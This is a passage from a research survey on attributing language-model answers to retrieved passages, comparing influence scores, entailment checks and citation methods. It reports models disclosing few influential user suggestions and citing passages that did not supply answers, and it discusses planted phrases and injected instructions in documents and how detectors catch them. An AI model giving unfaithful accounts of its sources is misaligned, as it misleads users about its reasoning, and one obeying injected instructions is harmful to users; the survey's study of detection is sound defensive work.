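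Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, measured accuracy by testing what happens when information is removed. They counted a piece of information as influential if the model gave the answer it pointed to when the information was present, but gave that answer in at most one of four attempts without it. They asked eleven frontier models 1,708 questions, each with a user's suggested answer attached, and told the models to end by naming any supplied information that their answer depended on.

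Nine of the eleven models disclosed only 1 to 31% of influential suggestions. Claude Opus 5.5 disclosed 10% and GPT-6.1 Sol disclosed 17%. GPT-5 mini disclosed 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. These suggestions came from a user, and models may treat retrieved passages differently.

Training helped smaller models report what influenced their answers. Zhou and colleagues rewrote only the final line of a model's own responses, naming the information if removing it would have changed the answer and writing "none" otherwise. Training on these examples raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy on user suggestions from 0.49, no better than guessing, to 0.86. On passages written to argue for a wrong answer, accuracy rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84. However, a model trained only on user suggestions got worse at reporting the influence of search results.

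Even a perfectly trained model of this kind would be a poor guide to which passages support its answer. In the *Middlemarch* example, it should indicate that its answer relied on none of the passages, although one of them names the author.

### Did the planted words influence the answer?

Khan and Bhuyan describe the Batman cartoon as a source that the model did not use. Their control shows that the planted words caused the citation to move, because the citation returns to the original passage without them. The control doesn't show whether the words also affected the answer.

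The model had already named Heath Ledger before the words were planted, so it could give that answer without them. But the second answer came from a new run on a different prompt, and the work on copying heads and contextual entrainment showed that a name can become more probable wherever in the prompt it appears. The model may have taken "Heath Ledger" partly from the end of the cartoon summary. In that case the citation would correctly report influence, even though the summary doesn't support the answer. In an early version of their paper, Wallat and colleagues concede that their test assumes the inserted text doesn't change what the model bases its answer on, and that checking this would require examining the model's internal states.

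Some planted phrases may provide a little support. The altered cartoon summary discusses the Joker and ends with "Heath Ledger plays the", which many readers would complete with "Joker". Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model told to answer from the passages might reasonably cite one that contains the words of the claim, and they haven't checked by hand how often this explains a result. The random passages are a cleaner test because a reader couldn't infer "Apollo Creed" from, for example, the Nixon article. Planting has less effect on these passages.

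The date-editing experiment by Abbas and colleagues gives better evidence that models cite passages that did not supply the answer. The four models with at least 3 billion parameters attached a citation to 89 to 100% of the answers they gave from memory, even though no passage still contained the original date. A model therefore doesn't need matching words in a passage to attach a citation to an answer it gives from memory.

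Running an attribution method on the planted prompts would show whether the phrase influenced the answer, but the result would depend on the method. Suppose a prompt contains both the passage stating that Mary Okafor founded the Larkhill Observatory and the Nixon article with her name pasted at the end. The probabilities are invented.

| Text in the prompt | Probability of "Mary Okafor" |
|---|---|
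| Founding passage and planted name | 0.92 |
| Founding passage only | 0.90 |
| Planted name only | 0.40 |
| Neither | 0.02 |

The planted name has a leave-one-out score of ln(0.92/0.90), or 0.02, which suggests that a citation to the Nixon article would be post-rationalized. Its Shapley value is 1.51, compared with 2.32 for the founding passage, which suggests substantial influence. The two scores differ because the planted name is almost redundant, like the duplicate passages about Larkhill.

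Because of this redundancy, a score for one prompt can't show which text the model drew on. Comparing many prompts would be more informative. If the planted phrases that the model cites have consistently higher scores than those it doesn't cite, its citations follow influence at least to some extent. If the scores are about the same, the model is probably choosing citations by matching words, a process that has little to do with how it produced the answer. Since a statement can be any run of tokens, one could also score the citation marker and compare the sources that made "[4]" more probable with those that made "Heath Ledger" more probable.

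The same data would test the attribution methods. The Nixon article cannot support a claim about an observatory, so any high score it received would be due to repeated words. Counting such scores over hundreds of prompts would give a failure rate for each method, at least for planted text.

Neither planting study includes this analysis, and no one else appears to have published it. Abbas and colleagues ran the closest test, on leave-one-out and ContextCite, but they replaced dates instead of planting phrases, so their results don't show how the methods treat a repeated name in an irrelevant passage.

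*ProvenAI* (2026) compares a model's citations with the effects of removing documents for a single ordinary question, whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood were of the same nationality. The model correctly answered that both were American and cited exactly the two documents that the dataset lists as evidence. Removing one of those two had little effect, while removing any one of seven uncited documents changed either the answer or the citations. Those changes may have been only in the citations, so the example doesn't show that the seven documents influenced the answer.

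## Can influence and support be measured together?

An influence score can show that the model got Mary Okafor's name from the passage about her lectures, and an entailment checker can show that the passage doesn't establish who founded the observatory. A reader needs both facts, and the simplest way to get them is to run the two methods one after the other.

### Attribute, then check

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried this with ContextCite. They reasoned that a statement is less likely to be accurate if the sources that produced it don't also support it. Llama-3-8B gave short answers to 1,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, and each answer then went through four steps:

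1. ContextCite scores every sentence of the context, using 256 runs of the model, and keeps the top few.
2. The model merges the question and its answer into a complete statement, such as "The capital of France is Paris".
3. The same model reads only the top sources and answers yes or no to whether one can conclude the statement from them.
4. The probability of "yes" becomes the verification score.

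For HotpotQA, the model received every document that contained a top sentence. This helps when a fact depends on a neighbouring sentence, for example to identify who "he" is.

The researchers used AUC (also called AUROC) to measure how well the verification score separated right answers from wrong ones. On both datasets, the AUC was substantially higher when the model read only the top sources than when it read the whole context.

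This AUC measures accuracy, not support, because nobody judged whether the top sources entailed the answers. If Llama-3-8B replied "yes" because it had learned in training that Paris is the capital of France, the AUC would rise just the same. It's also unclear why the top sources helped. In a separate experiment, Llama-3-8B answered questions better from the top sources than from the full context, so it may judge better when it has less to read. Testing it on equally short extracts chosen by a search engine would show whether choosing sources by influence helped.

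The procedure should work well in the Larkhill example. The lecture passage ranks first, a competent checker rejects it, and the system can report that the passage influenced the answer without supporting it. The procedure may fail in the *Middlemarch* example, because the passage that names George Eliot scores only 0.06 and may not rank high enough to be checked. Running the checker on every retrieved passage would fix this and take little extra computation, since a prompt usually holds only a handful, but the checker could still make errors.

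Goo and colleagues also search for a source and verify it in separate steps, but they find candidates by word matching instead of influence. BM25 ranked the marked passage first for 68.6% of their questions. If the only aim is to check a claim, influence scores may take more computation than is needed to choose what to check.

### Comparing what the answers mean

Leave-one-out scores depend on the probability of exact words. Worledge and colleagues suggested comparing whole outputs instead, with an evaluator they call counterfactual textual entailment. They defined it for training data, where it requires retraining the model without a document. For a retrieved passage *d*, one only has to remove *d* from the prompt and let the model answer again. If *y*′ is the new answer and *s* the original statement, then

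$$v(s, d) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y' \text{ does not entail } s, \\ 0 & \text{if it does.} \end{cases}$$

In an example from Worledge and colleagues, someone asks for the diameter of the moon and the model answers "3,475 kilometers". If the model writes "3,475,000 meters" without the source, the source gets no credit, because the meaning is the same. If it writes "At least 3,000 kilometers", the source gets credit, because the new answer no longer gives the exact figure. As of 2023, they knew of no one who had tried such a method on language models.

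The method would solve the problem with date formats, since "28 March 2004" and "March 28, 2004" entail each other. But it checks entailment in only one direction. If the original answer were "At least 3,000 kilometers" and the model wrote "3,475 kilometers" without the source, the source would get no credit, even though the answer had become more precise. Requiring each answer to entail the other would catch this change.

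Despite the word "entailment", this is still a measure of influence, because it compares one answer with another and never compares the source with the answer. The lecture passage would get full credit, since without it the model would probably give a different name or none. The passage about *Middlemarch* would get no credit. If the context contained two copies of the same fact, neither would get credit, because removing one leaves the other.

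A yes-or-no result can also miss large changes in probability. If the model always writes its most probable answer, a passage that raises that answer's probability from 0.51 to 0.99 shows no effect. One remedy is to sample, say, 20 answers with the passage and 20 without it, and compare how many in each set entail the statement. That would take far more computation than a leave-one-out score, which doesn't require generating new text. Zhou and colleagues' test for influential information used the same idea on a small scale.

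*CUE-R* (2026) also compares outputs after edits to single retrieved items, but it measures correctness, grounding and confidence instead of entailment between the two answers. With Qwen-3 8B and GPT-5.2, removing or replacing an item substantially reduced correctness and grounding. Duplicating an item often left the answer unchanged but still changed the models' behaviour somewhat, which a comparison of answers alone would miss.

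### Citations that are necessary and sufficient

SelfCite, the method Chuang and colleagues used to improve LongCite-8B's citations, combines two scores, one for whether the statement needs the cited sentences *E* and one for whether they are enough on their own:

$$\text{necessity} = \log p(s \mid C) - \log p(s \mid C \setminus E),$$
$$\text{sufficiency} = \log p(s \mid E) - \log p(s \mid C).$$

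Adding the necessity and sufficiency scores cancels log *p*(*s* | *C*) and leaves the reward given earlier. On HotpotQA, choosing among LongCite-8B's proposals by necessity alone raised its F1 from 64.1 to 66.6. Sufficiency alone raised it to 67.0, and the sum of the two raised it to 68.8.

The question about the coup in Kinshasa shows why scoring sets of sentences can help with connecting facts. Using the probabilities from the earlier table, the reward is ln(0.80/0.10), or 2.08, for citing the coup report alone and ln(0.90/0.05), or 2.89, for citing both documents. Citing the document that names the capital therefore increases the reward, even though that document's leave-one-out score was only 0.12.

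However, the formula doesn't penalise extra sentences. Adding a sentence that makes the statement even slightly more probable can raise the score, and adding an irrelevant one doesn't lower it. Chuang and colleagues therefore excluded citations of more than 384 tokens, unless they consisted of a single sentence. In training, they also padded the shorter, rejected citations with random nearby sentences to keep the model from learning to prefer longer citations. Without the padding, the average citation grew to 152.9 tokens, and precision on HotpotQA was 62.9 instead of 82.3.

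A more basic objection is that SelfCite inherits the blind spots of ablation. The rewards below use the invented probabilities from the earlier examples.

| Context | Citation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lecture passage only | The lecture passage | 8.65 |
| Two passages that name Okafor as founder | One of them | 0.00 |
| Two passages that name Okafor as founder | Both | 3.81 |
| Passage that names the author of *Middlemarch* | That passage | 0.06 |

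The citation that doesn't support its statement has the highest reward. A reader needs only one of the two founding passages, but citing either one gets no reward because the other can replace it. The sufficiency score alone is more useful here, because it is −0.02 for either founding passage and would be −3.81 for an irrelevant one, which shows that one founding passage is enough. Sufficiency doesn't help with the *Middlemarch* statement, which stays probable whatever the prompt contains.

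Chuang and colleagues would not count all of this as failure, because they hold that citations should point to the sources a model uses, not to any that merely support the claim. Yet they report their average gain of 5.3 points on LongBench-Cite, which measures support. They break the results down by task but not by whether the model already knew the fact, so the average could hide poor results on familiar facts.

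### Recording how the model wrote the answer

The methods above reconstruct influence after the model has written its answer. Wan, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *GenerationPrograms*, instead had GPT-4o plan each sentence as a short Python program. The program selects sentences from the documents and applies one or more operations to them: paraphrasing a sentence, compressing it, fusing several into one, or extracting it unchanged. A language model carries out each operation, following an instruction in the program. The citations are the sentences the program used.

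This design connects influence to support. The answer is built from the selected sentences, and if the output of every operation follows from its input, the final sentence follows from the selected ones. Wan and colleagues checked the operations with TRUE, the entailment checker from the MIRAGE experiments. It classified 85.8% of the outputs as following from their inputs on ASQA and 95.5% on LFQA, another set of questions with long answers. If errors were independent, a sentence that took two operations on ASQA would have about a 74% chance of passing both checks.

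They compared the method with ALCE, which prompts the same model to write the answer and its citations together. The table gives results for citations to single sentences. Answer quality is measured by exact match with reference answers for ASQA and by word overlap with a reference answer for LFQA.

| Dataset | Method | Attribution F1 | Sentences without a citation | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
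| ASQA | ALCE | 54.2 | 16.3% | 42.3 |
| ASQA | GenerationPrograms | 79.4 | 0% | 41.0 |
| LFQA | ALCE | 54.0 | 35.9% | 39.9 |
| LFQA | GenerationPrograms | 82.8 | 0% | 32.3 |

The citations improved a great deal, partly because every sentence had one. Answer quality on LFQA fell by 7.6 points, though Wan and colleagues found a smaller loss when people or stronger language models judged the answers.

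When an operation's output failed the check, Wan and colleagues generated five new versions and kept the first that passed. F1 rose to 83.4 on ASQA and 85.5 on LFQA. On ASQA, TRUE was both the check and the grader, so some of the gain follows from the selection itself. The LFQA gain is more convincing because GPT-4o did the grading there. A system that writes its answer in one go has no intermediate steps to repair in this way.

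The record covers how the answer is written, but not how GPT-4o plans it. GPT-4o reads all the documents before it writes a program, so a document can affect which sentences the model selects, or what its instructions contain, without being cited. An instruction that an attacker hid in a document could work this way. Wan and colleagues also place multi-hop inference outside the method's scope, which rules out questions like the one about Kinshasa.

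They also applied the method to existing answers by having the model write a program that could have produced the text. On LFQA, the cited sentences matched human annotations with an F1 of 47.4, compared with 7.8 when they prompted a model to find the sources. A program that could have produced an answer isn't necessarily how the model produced it, so the method may be post-rationalizing here, even if its citations support the answer well and they describe it as contributive attribution.

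### Edits that separate words from meaning

None of these proposals shows how much of an influence score comes from repeated words. Researchers could test this by editing a source to change its wording but not its meaning, or its meaning but little of its wording. The table lists the predicted effects of four edits to a passage that states the same thing as the answer "Mary Okafor founded the Larkhill Observatory." The predictions for a pure support score depend only on the text, while those for a pure influence score also depend on what the model responds to.

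| Edited passage | Support | Influence if the model copies words | Influence if the model follows the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Paraphrase:** "Larkhill Observatory owes its existence to Mary Okafor." | Stays | Falls for the changed words | Stays about the same |
| **Negation:** "Mary Okafor did not found the Larkhill Observatory." | Lost | Stays about the same | Falls, perhaps below zero |
| **Answer swap:** "Peter Lindqvist founded the Larkhill Observatory." | Lost | Falls | Falls, perhaps below zero |
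| **Subject swap:** "Mary Okafor founded the Fernhill Observatory." | Lost | Stays high for the name | Falls |

Swapping the name in the answer, the most obvious edit, is a poor test because all three columns change in the same direction. Negating the claim or swapping the observatory is more informative, since either edit keeps Okafor's name and removes the support. Paraphrasing tests the opposite case, keeping the support and removing the answer's words, but it only works if the important words have synonyms, which most names don't.

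The answer has to stay fixed during the test. If the model may answer again after the swap, it will probably name Lindqvist, and the edited passage will both influence and support the new answer. With the original statement *s* held in place, one can compare its probability under the original context *C* and the edited context *C*′:

$$\Delta = \log p(s \mid C) - \log p(s \mid C').$$

Suppose the founding passage gives "Mary" a probability of 0.90 and "Okafor" 0.99, as before, and the negated passage gives them 0.30 and 0.95 (also invented numbers). The leave-one-out score falls from 9.09 to 7.96, so Δ is 1.14 when calculated from the unrounded scores. About an eighth of the original score depends on whether the passage affirms or denies the claim. A system could report Δ next to the leave-one-out score as an estimate of how much the passage's meaning mattered.

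Editing might also help with *Middlemarch*, as replacing dates helped Abbas and colleagues. If editing the passage to deny George Eliot's authorship lowered the probability of her name from 0.90 to 0.30, Δ would be 1.10, compared with a leave-one-out score of 0.06. This would show that the model was reading the passage, but it wouldn't prove that the original passage had contributed much, since a surprising denial has an influence of its own.

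Any edit also changes things besides words and meaning, such as prompt length. *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?* (Du, 2026) shows how to control for this, although it measures whether edits repair wrong answers, not whether they change attribution scores. Adding missing evidence repaired 197 of 600 wrong answers from Qwen3-4B. Deleting passages that an entailment model had found not to support the right answer repaired 162 of 1,190. But in a separate sample, the additions lengthened the prompt by about 57 tokens on average, and the deletions shortened it by about 451. Du therefore repeated the edits in that sample with irrelevant text of matching length in the same positions. Differences of 22.3 percentage points for additions and 10.1 for deletions remained, so the content of the passages mattered. A negation test needs a similar control, such as inserting "not" into an unrelated sentence.

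### A precedent from training data

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) used entity swaps to test methods that trace an output to training data. They objected that existing tests reward word matching. On one such test, for Llama-3.1-8B, the word-matching method BM25 placed 86.6% of the labelled supporting facts in its top 50, compared with 25.7% for the best influence method.

For their own test, they chose 20 entities and replaced each with a wrong one in half of the training examples that had it as the answer. One corrupted example gave Canada as the place where caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, was created. A model trained on such examples also completed "Pietro Ferrero's life ended in" with "Canada". An attribution method had to find the corrupted examples behind such answers.

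BM25 now found 31.3% of them for Llama-3.1-8B. Grad-Sim, which compares the directions in which two examples would push the model's weights, found 62.6%. A simple comparison of the model's internal representations found 62.5%, so this result alone doesn't prove that measuring influence is necessary. The difference between these two methods was larger after retraining. Jiao and colleagues removed each method's top ten examples per entity and retrained the model. The model still gave the false answer in 20.2% of cases after they removed the representation method's examples, but in only 1.0% after they removed Grad-Sim's.

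The contrast was even sharper in the older test. An influence method called LESS was far worse than BM25 at finding support, placing only 3.6% of the labelled supporting facts in its top 50. But its top ten examples had more influence. Removing them and retraining left the model right 29.3% of the time, compared with 39.3% when BM25's top ten were removed.

*DATE-LM* separates influence from word matching but not from support. A sentence about the origin of a cheese doesn't entail anything about where Pietro Ferrero died, though Jiao and colleagues call such examples supporting evidence. A test for retrieved passages would need separate labels for influence and support.

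### Similar tests for retrieved passages

No published study appears to have applied paraphrase, negation and entity swaps to context-attribution scores in RAG, but most of the materials for one exist. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) contains 63,372 evidence pairs in which an edited document supports the opposite of a claim, while the entities and surrounding text stay the same. The pairs were built to test retrieval, but one could put each version in a prompt and compute Δ. *COFFEQA* (2026) includes instructions for making a language model swap the answer in a passage while changing as little else as possible, to produce training data.

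*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) applies 19 kinds of edit, including negations, wrong entities and reversed causes, to claims instead of sources. These edits are enough to test a checker but are less suitable for influence scores, because an edited claim is a different sequence of words with its own probability, so its score can't be compared directly with the original's.

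Two studies come closer to the missing test. Afendulev and colleagues gave models a document stating that the capital of France is Tokyo. A model that answers "Tokyo" almost certainly isn't answering from memory, so this is an unusually clear case of influence. But they examined what the models reported about their sources, not attribution scores. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) tested attribution scores, but for the conversation turns that led a model to give an unsafe reply. When each user turn was paraphrased, the rank correlation between the old and new scores was only 0.419. If scores for retrieved passages are as sensitive to wording, rankings of sources with the same content could differ considerably. The result doesn't show whether the scores were unreliable or the model itself reacted differently to the new wording.

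### Which measure suits which purpose?

Support is what matters for checking a claim. Worledge and colleagues point out that a few good sources are enough, so a method doesn't have to find every source that supports the claim. The quality of the sources matters too, because a false passage can entail a false answer.

Finding a source that the model misread requires measuring both influence and support. A passage with high influence and no support is the best place to start looking, because searching by influence alone would also turn up every passage the model read correctly. Worledge and colleagues also recommend combining the two measures to debug a model, because the most influential training documents may be unrelated to the content of a faulty answer.

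Detecting injected instructions requires measuring influence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that ContextCite ranked the injection first in more than 95% of cases, but most of those cases came from the attack on Llama-3-8B described earlier. For Phi-3-mini, the rate was 90% on 20 handwritten attacks and 85% on 22 attacks that used optimized strings of characters. One of the misses was an instruction to mention 10-ball, a form of pool, in an answer about a Japanese player. The instruction didn't rank first because it accounted for little of the answer, which otherwise followed the article. Scoring each statement separately might have revealed the instruction's influence.

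These tests used only documents that contained a successful attack, so they don't show how often false alarms occur. Every harmless document also has a top-ranked source. Checking whether those sources support the answer would clear many of them, but an attacker can get around the check by planting a plain false statement, which would both influence and support the answer.

Crediting authors also depends on influence, and it requires more of the scores. Worledge and colleagues, who discuss payment for training data, want a method that misses no major contributor and gives the same result each time. For retrieved passages, Shapley values would be fairer than leave-one-out scores to two authors who had independently published the same fact, but under either method the lecture passage's author would be paid well for supplying a name. Publishers could exploit this by filling their pages with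 likely answers, so a payment scheme might reasonably require that a passage support the statement before paying its author.
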